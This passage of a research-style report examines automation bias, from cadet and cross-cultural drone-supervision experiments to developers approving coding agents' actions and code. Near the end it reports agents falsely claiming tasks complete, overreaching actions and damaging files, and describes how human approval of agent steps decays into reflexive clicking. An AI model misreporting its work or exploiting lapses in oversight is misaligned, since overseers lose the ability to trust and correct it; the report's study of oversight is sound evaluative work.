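The model also provides little evidence that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. They scored much higher than the public on AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model accounted for the other factors. The model tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found. Still, something other than AI background has to explain most of the gap between the groups.

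The three years between the surveys may also matter. The researchers argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people still knew little about AI. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by 2025 young people had had many more chances to see an AI give a confident wrong answer, so civilians of the cadets' age might have been warier by then too.

All the cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, with an average of 78 people in each. Comparing the cadets with young Americans alone would remove differences between nations, but the sample would be very small. The academy also selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful than average before they arrived. Researchers could separate the effects of selection and training by comparing new cadets with those about to graduate or, better still, by randomly assigning some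 cadets to a course on automation bias.

The cadets' response to the descriptions of testing is the most promising sign of calibration, because an operator should rely more on a system that has passed thorough tests. In this experiment, however, the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets made sensible use of what they had been told but did not detect which advice was better. Relying on what they are told could mislead them if a supplier exaggerated its test results, or if their superiors taught them to trust a system too much, as happened to the Patriot crews of 2003.

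Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests such training could be effective, but that the cadets' education is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A trial with sergeants who operate air-defence systems would be more relevant to a buyer than another trial with cadets.

### From a survey to an operations room

No answer in either survey could cause a real aircraft to be shot down, and *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that such low stakes may exaggerate automation bias. Nine of the studies it reviewed found evidence of the bias and four did not. Several of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four that found no evidence used domain experts on tasks that suited their work. Other studies that gave experts realistic tasks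 did find bias, but their evidence was much weaker. Experts differ from online participants in knowledge as well as motivation, so this comparison does not show that higher stakes alone make people more careful.

To make the stakes feel more real, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people identify enemy combatants and civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill them. When a robot disagreed at random, participants reversed most of their decisions, a higher rate than in the aircraft experiment. People can therefore defer heavily even when they are thinking about life and death, but the deaths were imaginary. *The Development of Overtrust* discusses the same weakness in an experiment where trusting a robot could lead to the death of a fictional cat, since participants might have chosen differently if their own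 pet had been in danger.

The aircraft experiment also leaves out several conditions that can make operators more dependent on a machine:

- Participants answered before they saw the advice. A Patriot crew saw the machine's label first, with no earlier judgement of its own to defend.
- The advice was wrong half the time and the survey lasted only ten rounds. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations may stop checking.
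- Participants could make only errors of commission. The experiment had no rounds in which the AI stayed silent about a threat, so it could not measure errors of omission.

The results are therefore more useful for comparing people under identical conditions than for predicting how often a crew will follow a wrong label. A buyer who used the cadets' 8% as an error rate for operators would be relying on a number from an unusually easy situation.

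### Training and design changes that reduce over-reliance

Experiments that vary the training but keep the task the same are better evidence that training works. The NASA report *Automation* examines errors of omission and commission in two-person crews. In research from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make either error. If the cadets' education works in the same way, it would improve their results in the aircraft experiment without making them better at noticing what a system has missed.

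People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being warned that it can. In one laboratory experiment, 24 people diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who had experienced its rare failures during training later checked it more carefully, but they were still at risk of following a wrong diagnosis. Related research found that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a period of reliable performance does. These findings leave open how long the extra care lasts once operators return to a system that almost never fails.

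Designers can also make wrong advice easier to reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. People with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors. If accepting a target label takes one click and changing it takes five, some operators will accept labels they doubt.

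Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. An AI identifying an aircraft could highlight the wing tip that led to its answer, which the operator could compare with the guide in a second or two. A list of probabilities would add reading without giving the operator anything to check. The cadet study cites a similar lesson from Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), that the most effective designs encourage people to question the advice and verify it independently.

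Kahn and colleagues recommend combining training and design with organisational changes. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that armed forces are well placed to do this because they control their personnel's training and procedures. She also gives an example of when operators should leave the machine alone. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

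General suspicion of machines would therefore be a poor goal for training. A trial of a course for operators should include two advisers whose descriptions match their performance, for example one that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time. The evaluators would randomly assign operators to take the course or not, then count how often each group accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice when the adviser contradicts their first answer. If the course works, trained operators will follow the better adviser more often and the worse one less, but if it only makes them suspicious, they will follow both less. Repeating the test six months later, with some rounds in which the adviser overlooks a threat, would show whether the effect lasts and whether it extends to errors of omission.

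## National culture and trust in automation

Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment covered nine countries but was about knowledge of AI, not nationality. In a more direct test, 360 students, 120 each in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, supervised simulated drones with two automated aids, one for finding targets and one for avoiding collisions. *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation* (Chien, 2016) gives the fullest account. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) covers the target aid, and *Influence of culture, transparency, trust, and degree of automation on automation use* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) covers the collision aid. The same people did both tasks in the same sessions, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other.

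### Two theories of national culture

The researchers chose the three countries because two theories predict that they will differ. One is Geert Hofstede's, which draws on surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973 and scores countries on several dimensions, three of which are relevant here. Power distance is the degree to which less powerful people accept unequal power. Individualism is the degree to which people look after themselves and their close family instead of a larger group. Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by unknown situations.

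| Hofstede's scores (0–100) | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 40 | 58 | 66 |
| Individualism | 91 | 17 | 37 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 69 | 85 |

An operator used to high power distance might treat a machine's advice as an order from an authority and check it less. An operator who dislikes uncertainty might want clear reasons for the advice and react badly when the machine fails.

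The other theory sorts cultures by the source of people's self-worth. In dignity cultures, such as the United States, people judge themselves by their own standards, the law protects agreements, and people trust strangers until given a reason not to. In face cultures, such as Taiwan, self-worth depends on the opinion of others and on a person's place in a stable hierarchy. Institutions enforce the rules, so people can cooperate without much trust. In honour cultures, such as Turkey, hierarchies are unstable, and people have to claim and defend their standing. They are slow to trust strangers or institutions.

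Chien therefore predicted that the Americans would start with the most trust. The Turkish participants would build trust slowly, need to see the reasons for the machine's recommendations and take longest to recover trust after a failure. The Taiwanese would accept recommendations they did not understand and keep relying on an unreliable aid. Chien attributes this deference to high power distance, but Turkey scores higher than Taiwan on Hofstede's measure of it. The two theories lead to different predictions about who would defer most, so deference in either country would have been consistent with one of them.

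The students' own values did not match Hofstede's scores either. In *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues report that the Americans scored highest on uncertainty avoidance and the Turkish students lowest on power distance, the reverse of Hofstede's order. None of the three values explained more than 4% of the variation in trust between individuals. If the national groups behaved differently, these values are probably not the main reason.

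### Finding targets with an unreliable aid

After 20 minutes of training, each participant supervised five drones in two ten-minute sessions. When a drone reached its destination, it sent back a blurred picture. The aid put a red border around the picture if it probably contained the target, yellow if it might, and green if it probably did not. The aid also marked the suspected object in pictures with red or yellow borders. The participant could attack, declare the area safe, or wait three seconds for a sharper picture. Red and green cues were right 80% of the time for all participants. Yellow cues were right 80% of the time for half of the participants and 20% for the rest. In one of the two sessions, the drones flew twice as fast, which brought more pictures and more potential collisions.

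In every country, a more reliable aid raised trust and increased the share of pictures participants classified correctly by 2 to 4 percentage points. Workload had a less consistent effect. Chien, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Influence of Cultural Factors in Dynamic Trust in Automation*, found that the Taiwanese and Turkish participants trusted the aid more when the drones flew fast, while the Americans' trust hardly changed. But participants overall followed the aid's suggestions less often in the fast sessions, so higher stated trust went with lower reliance.

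The table shows the averages by country. The shares of right and wrong suggestions are calculated from the published figures. The Americans, for example, followed 66% of suggestions. They followed a wrong suggestion in 12% of all cases, so they followed a right one in 54%. They also rejected a right suggestion in 6% of cases. The aid was therefore right in 60% of cases, and they followed it in 90% of those.

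| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation beforehand (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Suggestions followed | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| Right suggestions followed (A) | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Wrong suggestions rejected (R) | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Rate of checking the sharper picture | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Pictures classified correctly | 82% | 80% | 76% |

The three groups followed the aid equally often, although they differed clearly in how much they said they trusted automation. The Turkish participants followed more of its wrong suggestions and rejected more of its right ones. In signal detection terms, their threshold for following a suggestion was almost the same as the Americans' (c of about −0.4 for both), but their sensitivity was lower (d′ of about 1.4 against 1.8). Distrust of the aid should have made their threshold stricter, so the Turkish participants seem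 more likely to have found the pictures harder to judge or examined them less carefully. They also checked the sharper picture least often, although Chien had predicted that honour cultures would be more vigilant than dignity cultures. More practice or checking would probably help them more than reassurance about the aid.

Stated trust also predicted little about individuals. Its correlation with following the aid was 0.14, so it explained about 2% of the variation. Among the Turkish participants, the correlation was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

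### Accepting new routes

In the collision task, a detector checked for drones about to collide or enter a danger area. One group in each country had no help with this task. A second saw the conflicts highlighted on the map and had to reroute the drones by hand. A third was offered a new route, which they could accept with one click without seeing the route or any marking of the conflict. A fourth got both the highlighting and the offer. Each group had 30 people per country.

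One alert in ten was false, but the new routes always avoided the conflict. No group accepted every offer, although Chien and colleagues point out that doing so would have prevented all damage from drones coming too close to each other and caused only a few unnecessary detours.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes accepted, planner alone | 6.6 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Routes accepted, planner with highlighting | 13.4 | 14.7 | 13.0 |
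| Damage between drones, no help | 16.3 | 16.4 | 22.1 |
| Damage, highlighting alone | 11.9 | 13.0 | 17.5 |
| Damage, planner alone | 14.2 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| Damage, planner with highlighting | 9.4 | 8.9 | 10.4 |

With the planner alone, Turkish participants accepted only 22% of the routes offered, while Taiwanese participants accepted more than twice as many. Highlighting the conflict doubled acceptance in the United States and tripled it in Turkey. This removed most of the difference between countries, and what remained was small enough to be due to chance.

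Trust was lowest for the planner alone in all three countries. With highlighting added, the Turkish participants still trusted the aid less than the others did but accepted almost as many routes. Chien and colleagues argue that people need trust mainly when they cannot see a machine's reasons. Consistent with this, trust and acceptance correlated at 0.30 with the planner alone and only 0.09 with highlighting.

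They also conclude that, with the planner alone, trust influenced acceptance strongly in Turkey (a correlation of 0.44), moderately in the United States (0.27) and not at all in Taiwan (0.17). This is less convincing, because the figures come from only 30 people per country, each counted twice. Even if every session had come from a different person, a gap as large as the one between Turkey and Taiwan would arise by chance about one time in ten.

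Chien and colleagues describe the Taiwanese participants' readiness to accept unexplained routes as automation bias. But every group relied on this planner too little, and the Taiwanese came closest to the right level. The researchers would have needed to offer some bad routes also to find out whether the Taiwanese were biased.

Highlighting alone also increased damage from danger areas, from between 1.3 and 1.7 without help to between 3.5 and 4.2. The researchers think that the small dots marking these areas were hard to see, and that the conspicuous red squares marking potential collisions drew attention away from them. A tester who measured only trust, or only collisions between drones, would have missed this increase.

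### How trust changes with experience

These sessions lasted ten minutes, while real operators use a system for months. Whether a national difference matters in the long run depends on whether it lies in people's initial trust or in how they respond to failures. Chien cites a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which trust fell after a fault and then gradually recovered, even as faults continued. Trust fell further after larger faults and recovered more slowly.

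A simple model reproduces the fall and recovery. Let T be an operator's trust, from 0 to 1. Each success closes a fraction a of the distance to full trust, and each failure removes a fraction b of the trust that the operator has:

After a success: new T = T + a(1 − T)

After a failure: new T = T − bT

If the aid is right with probability p, average trust settles where the gains and losses balance:

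Long-run T = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The starting value does not appear in this formula. The table shows the average trust of each of three invented operators over many possible sequences of successes and failures. The aid they use is right 90% of the time, and a = 0.1.

| Invented operator | At the start | After 10 uses | After 30 uses | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, mild response to failure (b = 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
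| Wary, mild response to failure (b = 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Trusting, strong response to failure (b = 0.6) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The wary operator's trust starts 0.20 below the trusting operator's, but the gap almost vanishes within 30 uses. The operator who reacts strongly to failures starts level with the trusting one but ends up permanently 0.15 lower. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, this second gap shrinks to 0.03, because failures are too rare to reduce trust much. In the model, all failures are equally serious and the operator notices each one, so it illustrates the difference but cannot forecast a real crew's trust.

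The drone experiment gives only weak evidence about how people respond to a machine's errors, because its "failures" could also be the participant's own mistake in rejecting a correct suggestion. After their first failure in the target task, the Americans followed 56% of suggestions, the Turkish participants 62% and the Taiwanese 65%. Across all failures, the three groups followed suggestions at almost the same rate (66% to 68%). Chien had expected the Turkish participants to be the slowest to resume using the aid, but they were not.

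The initial difference between Americans and Taiwanese had disappeared when they rated the two aids after using them, as the model would predict. The Turkish ratings stayed lower, except for highlighting alone. The lower ratings might reflect a lasting difference or too little experience. The researchers also changed the questions. They asked about automation in general beforehand, with smartphones as the example, and about the particular aid afterwards. A better study would ask the same questions about the same aid every few days for several weeks.

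### Equal scores and equal trust

Comparing trust across languages requires measurement equivalence, which means that people with the same trust give the same answers whichever version of the questionnaire they fill in. Suppose that the answer to an item depends on trust in this way:

Answer = intercept + loading × trust

An item's loading is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one point, and its intercept shifts all answers up or down. For example, an American and a Turkish student might both have a trust of 3.5 and answer an item with a loading of 1 in both languages. If the Turkish wording sounds stronger and lowers the intercept by 0.4, the American answers 3.5 and the Turkish student 3.1. The measured gap between the two groups before the experiment was 0.43, only slightly more than this hypothetical translation effect. One item in the questionnaire is "I can always rely on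 the conflict detector to ensure my performance". A translation that stressed "always" could easily lower agreement.

Chien cites a 2007 study by Wasti and colleagues, who found that a widely used questionnaire on trust between people performed poorly when they compared samples from the United States, Turkey and Singapore. Chien therefore developed a new questionnaire and narrowed it from 110 items to 18, half about automation in general and half about a particular system.

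The general half of the questionnaire failed the test of equal loadings across the three countries because one item on performance was less strongly related to the other items in Taiwan (a loading of 0.65) than in the United States (0.89) or Turkey (0.79). The specific half failed because one item had a loading of 0.56 in the United States and 0.75 in Turkey. Each half passed once Chien left out its weak item. But both items stayed in the final questionnaire, partly because a second measure of fit, less sensitive to sample size, had barely changed.

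These tests concern the loadings and the weights that connect parts of the questionnaire to overall trust. Equal loadings make it reasonable to compare correlations between countries, but comparing average scores also requires equal intercepts. The three countries did rank in the same order on an earlier, 32-item version of the general scale (3.69, 3.53 and 3.33), so the order does not depend on a few items. The number of routes accepted is stronger evidence, because clicking a button means the same thing in every language. Testers can also give both language versions of a questionnaire to bilingual people. If the same people score lower in one language, the wording is at least partly responsible.

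### Airline pilots and users of AI

Students from three universities may differ in many ways besides nationality. Airline pilots are a better group to compare because they share a profession, similar aircraft and many of the same procedures. In the 1990s Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt surveyed thousands of pilots from about a dozen countries and found national differences in attitudes to cockpit automation. Chien also cites a survey that Merritt published in 2000, which suggested that national culture has a meaningful influence even in such a specialised and regulated profession. These surveys are evidence that national differences in attitudes are not limited to student samples, though they did not record what crews do when automation fails.

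Recent studies of AI disagree about whether people in different countries differ only in their initial ratings of a system or also in how they respond to its behaviour. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people in four countries gave chatbots substantially different initial ratings but did not differ significantly in how they reacted to companion-like behaviour. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), whose first study had 1,100 participants in ten countries, found that the effect of humanlike design on trust depended on culture, and that designs that raised trust in some populations could lower it in others. The studies tested different chatbot features, so both may be right, and results for one feature do not reliably predict results for another.

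Differences in reliance can also be small. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants edited AI drafts that were either more explicit or left much unsaid, the style the researchers expected Japanese writers to prefer. On a scale where 1 means keeping the whole draft, the Japanese participants scored 0.90 for that style and 0.87 for the more explicit one. The Americans scored about 0.94 for both. Almost everyone kept most of the AI's text, and the cultural fit of the draft made very little difference. An email has no single right answer, so these scores cannot show whether either group relied on the AI too much.

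Countries that the theory puts in the same category, such as honour cultures, can differ too. *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026) surveyed 198 computing students in three countries that would normally count as honour cultures, and found average trust of 2.93 in Saudi Arabia, 3.20 in Kuwait and 3.24 in Jordan. The largest gap, 0.31, is not much smaller than the 0.43 between the American and Turkish students, although the questionnaires were different. However, the 0.31 gap is less than half the standard deviation within any of the three countries.

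### What nationality may stand in for

The differences between national groups in the drone experiment may reflect computer experience or field of study rather than culture. The Turkish participants used computers for about 18 hours a week, the Americans for 25 and the Taiwanese for 31. The American sample came from information science, while the other two came from business. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such differences between the student groups as an explanation. This explanation is more credible because the Turkish participants had about a third more damage than the others in the collision task even without the route planner, when distrust of it could not have affected their results.

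Familiarity with computers does not fully explain the differences in acceptance. The Taiwanese participants used computers most and accepted the most unexplained routes, but the Americans accepted only slightly more routes than the Turkish participants despite using computers much more. Some cultural influence is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from education, habits and other differences between the three universities.

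Outside the laboratory, the effects of nationality are hard to separate from those of training and employer, as the dispute over foreign pilots and the 737 MAX showed. A crew that ignores a good route planner is a problem whatever the reason, which is a fair argument for testing the crews who will use the system. But the remedy depends on the cause. Crews unfamiliar with the system need practice, a misleading translation needs better wording, and an airline that habitually punishes deviations needs to change its rules.

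National averages are also a poor guide to an individual operator's trust. The published statistics imply that nationality accounted for about 8% of the variation in initial trust among the students. If the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen Turkish participant would report more trust than a randomly chosen American about 30% of the time. An employer who selected or trained operators by nationality would often misjudge them, and could instead measure how each person uses the aid.

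Chien and colleagues suggest that it might be unwise to introduce driverless cars without steering wheels into honour cultures, but this goes further than their evidence allows. Their experiment supports testing such a car with Turkish passengers before selling it in Turkey, but it is weak evidence for how those passengers would respond. It is even weaker evidence for generalising from Istanbul students to the whole Middle East and Latin America.

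### Recruiting for a multinational trial

A buyer should recruit trial participants from the groups that will operate the system, and test them with their usual training, language and equipment. If crews from two countries will use it, the trial should include at least two employers in each. Otherwise, a difference between employers could be mistaken for a national one. Testers should also record participants' experience with similar technology and how well they do the task without the aid.

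The trial also has to be large enough. With 30 people in each of two groups, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting half a standard deviation, the tester needs about 64 people per group, and for a quarter, about 250. A small trial that finds no significant difference therefore does not show that the groups are alike. The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example 10 percentage points in the share of wrong advice that operators reject, and then check whether the results rule out a difference that large.

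If the groups differ, changing the display may be easier than writing a separate training course for each country. The drone experiment suggests trying this first, because showing people the conflict brought all three groups to nearly the same level of acceptance. But the tester would have to repeat the trial with some bad routes among the good ones, to check that the new display had not simply led everyone to accept routes regardless of quality.

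## Software developers who approve the work of AI agents

Software developers can now approve an AI agent's work as easily as the students supervising simulated drones could accept a new route, with one click. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write code and take actions, such as running commands or reading files. Developers can supervise it at two points. During the work, the agent may pause until a developer approves a single step, such as deleting a folder. Afterward, the result is usually submitted as a pull request, a set of changes that another developer reviews before merging it into the shared code.

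Developers who review code carefully may not be as careful when they approve an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure was 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Evaluators therefore have to test how developers approve both code and actions.

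### When review time runs out

An agent can multiply the code that a team writes without giving its reviewers any more hours. Suppose ten developers each submit one change a day, and a proper review takes 30 minutes:

10 changes × 30 minutes = 5 hours of review a day

If each developer sets aside 45 minutes a day for reviewing, the team has 7.5 hours, which is enough to keep up without agents. With agents, it submits 20 changes a day, which need 10 hours of review. The team can let five changes a day pile up, merge five without a proper review, or cut every review from 30 minutes to 22.5. Drone operators did worse above about 70% utilisation, and reviewing all 20 changes properly would put these developers at 133%. If the agents' changes are also 1.7 times as long and review time rises in proportion, the team has time to review fewer than nine of the 20.

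He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found similar pressure on reviewers at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Total volume rose 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

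| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These figures are based on reviewers' comments and approvals, and don't measure how long they spent reading. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. But the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silent approvals roughly doubled. Nearly all of the extra reviews were therefore approvals without comment, and reviewers are unlikely to have read those as closely as before.

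When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging or closing. Reviewers may have been more careful with AI-written code when they did examine it, or the code may have been harder to understand.

### Why a flat revert rate proves little

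The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes already merged, fell slightly over the period. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%, which could mean that reviewers rejected more or that authors abandoned more. Neither the revert rate nor the merge rate shows that human review stayed as good as before.

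The merge rate depends on the reviewers themselves, so lenient reviewers can keep it high. The revert rate counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. It can also stay flat while reviewers get much worse, as in this invented example:

| Invented team | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 100 | 100 |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 60 | 20 |
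| Faults merged | 40 | 80 |
| Reverts, if developers revert a quarter of merged faults | 10 | 20 |
| Reverts as a share of submitted changes | 1% | 1% |

In the hypothetical company, the reviewers' catch rate falls from 60% to 20% and twice as many faults get through, but the revert rate stays the same because the number of changes has also doubled. At the real company, reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 with AI use, while all pull requests rose by 1.8 and bug fixes by 2.6. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

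The data are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality. But by the end of the period they cover, automated reviewers handled more pull requests than people did, so if faults were kept out, human reviewers may not be the reason.

### Approving steps, or stepping in

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not necessarily mean that users are careless. The overall rate also does not show whether users rejected the dangerous requests.

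Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject a safe plan only because they prefer another approach.

Supervision changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work.)

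Automatic approval may be growing because people see hundreds of harmless requests and stop reading them. Another explanation is that experienced developers sensibly stop checking every step and watch for signs of trouble instead. Anthropic favoured the second explanation in February 2026, but in August, when it was arguing for replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, it wrote that many users were probably approving by reflex.

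Some evidence suggests that developers have sensible reasons for relaxing their oversight. Claude Code's original settings required approval for every action, so some users who loosened them were only adjusting the product to suit themselves. In a separate usage study, Anthropic found that people with more expertise in the subject of a task got more work from the agent per instruction and succeeded more often, though experts were only modestly ahead of intermediate users. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey also distinguished somewhat by risk. 21% often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without a close look, while 36% often let it go online or use connected tools that way.

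Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Many set limits in advance, watched the agent at work or reviewed the result afterwards. They adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task, the consequences of an action and time pressure, although time pressure has no bearing on how dangerous a command is. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

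The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Users still let more than nine turns in ten run without interruption, and The Decoder concluded that experienced users don't step in much more often. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Perhaps few of these interruptions prevented any harm. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have supervised the agent differently from the start. They had all signed up within the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

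Wu and colleagues' other results suggest that developers do not carefully match their scrutiny to risk. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These results are self-reported, and developers who know of security problems may be more honest about their own habits.

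Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive developer enough information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only cases where files were damaged, they cannot show how risky automatic approval is in general. A developer who approves a command without being shown its effects is not necessarily habituated to prompts, and more vigilance would not help.

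Both explanations probably apply to some developers. Developers can reasonably stop approving each step when actions are easy to undo, provided they watch the agent. The more harmful steps they stop in time, the better watching works, but neither approval rates nor interruption rates measure this.

### Experiments with planted problems

Anthropic tested whether people who approve an AI agent's actions step by step would reject a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

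This is the best evidence for habituation, with some reservations. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake had no consequences for them, and Anthropic was using the result to justify a change to its product. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the command. If it did not choose at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

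Anthropic also does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so the cause of the decline is unclear. If they rejected 3% of safe commands early on and 0.5% later, their sensitivity (d′) would have stayed at 0.93 and they would only have become more reluctant to reject commands. If they still rejected 3% later, d′ would have fallen to 0.24, which is close to guessing.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached. Those who reviewed each action separately approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Another group first wrote rules about what the agent was allowed to do, then reviewed only the actions that their rules sent to them. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, but because their own rules had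 selected those actions, the higher rate does not show that writing rules made people careless.

The gap between 60% and 13.6% may be largely due to how often bad actions appeared. A reviewer soon learns to expect trouble when seven actions in 18 are bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. This fits the vigilance experiments, in which people responded less readily to rare signals. The two studies also used different tasks and different people, so frequency may not explain the whole gap.

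Neither study planted faults in AI-written code, although a reviewer of finished changes has to find such faults. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) comes closer to this task, but not to measuring how many faults reviewers find. In that study, developers reviewed four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as written by a language model. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, developers looked longer at the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Extra time is therefore a doubtful substitute for counting the faults that reviewers find. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias, fatigue and calibration among reviewers of AI-written pull requests as subjects for future controlled studies.

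### Security analysts and their alerts

Cyber-security operations centres have had the same shortage of attention for longer. Analysts there decide which automated alerts are real attacks, and increasingly they also get an AI's written reasons for each alert. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites 2023 figures from the security company Vectra AI. Teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false. If they neglected real and false alerts equally often, they would miss about 500 real ones a day. Analysts presumably choose better than that, partly by learning to ignore whole types of alert that have usually been harmless. This habit is reasonable, but it can lead them to miss a real attack that produces the same type of alert.

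Conklin and colleagues propose matching the number of alerts to the operator's workload. Their example is a submarine technician who watches a network of nearly a thousand devices alongside other duties. Software would estimate how busy the technician is from the boat's depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres, and hold back low-value alerts at busy times. They recognise that this could teach the technician to approve whatever remains, so they would also require human review of a regular sample. They have not tested the idea. Its main assumption is that such data predict how well people review, which they call a hypothesis.

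In a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, analysts in a working operations centre used language models mostly to make sense of an incident and gather context, and seldom to decide the case. Analysts who work this way still form their own judgement, which a developer approving a finished change may never do.

### What an evaluation should measure

The main measure is the share of planted faults that reviewers catch at several workloads. The number caught is not enough, because it can stay the same while reviewers miss more faults. If one change in ten is faulty, a reviewer who handles ten changes a day and catches 70% of the faults finds an average of 0.7 a day and misses 0.3. At 20 changes a day and a catch rate of 35%, the reviewer still finds 0.7 but misses 1.3.

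The planted faults should resemble those that agents produce. About 40% of Wu and colleagues' respondents often saw agents claim that a task was complete when parts were missing or broken, and about as many often saw plausible but incorrect output. Evaluators should keep the faults rare, since frequent faults can exaggerate the harm, as in the mammogram experiments, or put reviewers on their guard. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault, so evaluators should also count objections to sound code.

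Evaluators should record how many minutes a reviewer spends on each change and how long the reviewer has already been working. If they place each fault at a random point in the session, they can separate the effect of tiredness from the difficulty of a particular fault. They should also record years of programming, months of using agents and familiarity with the code separately, because someone with 20 years of programming may be new to agents, and someone who has used agents every day for a year may have the strongest habit of approving.

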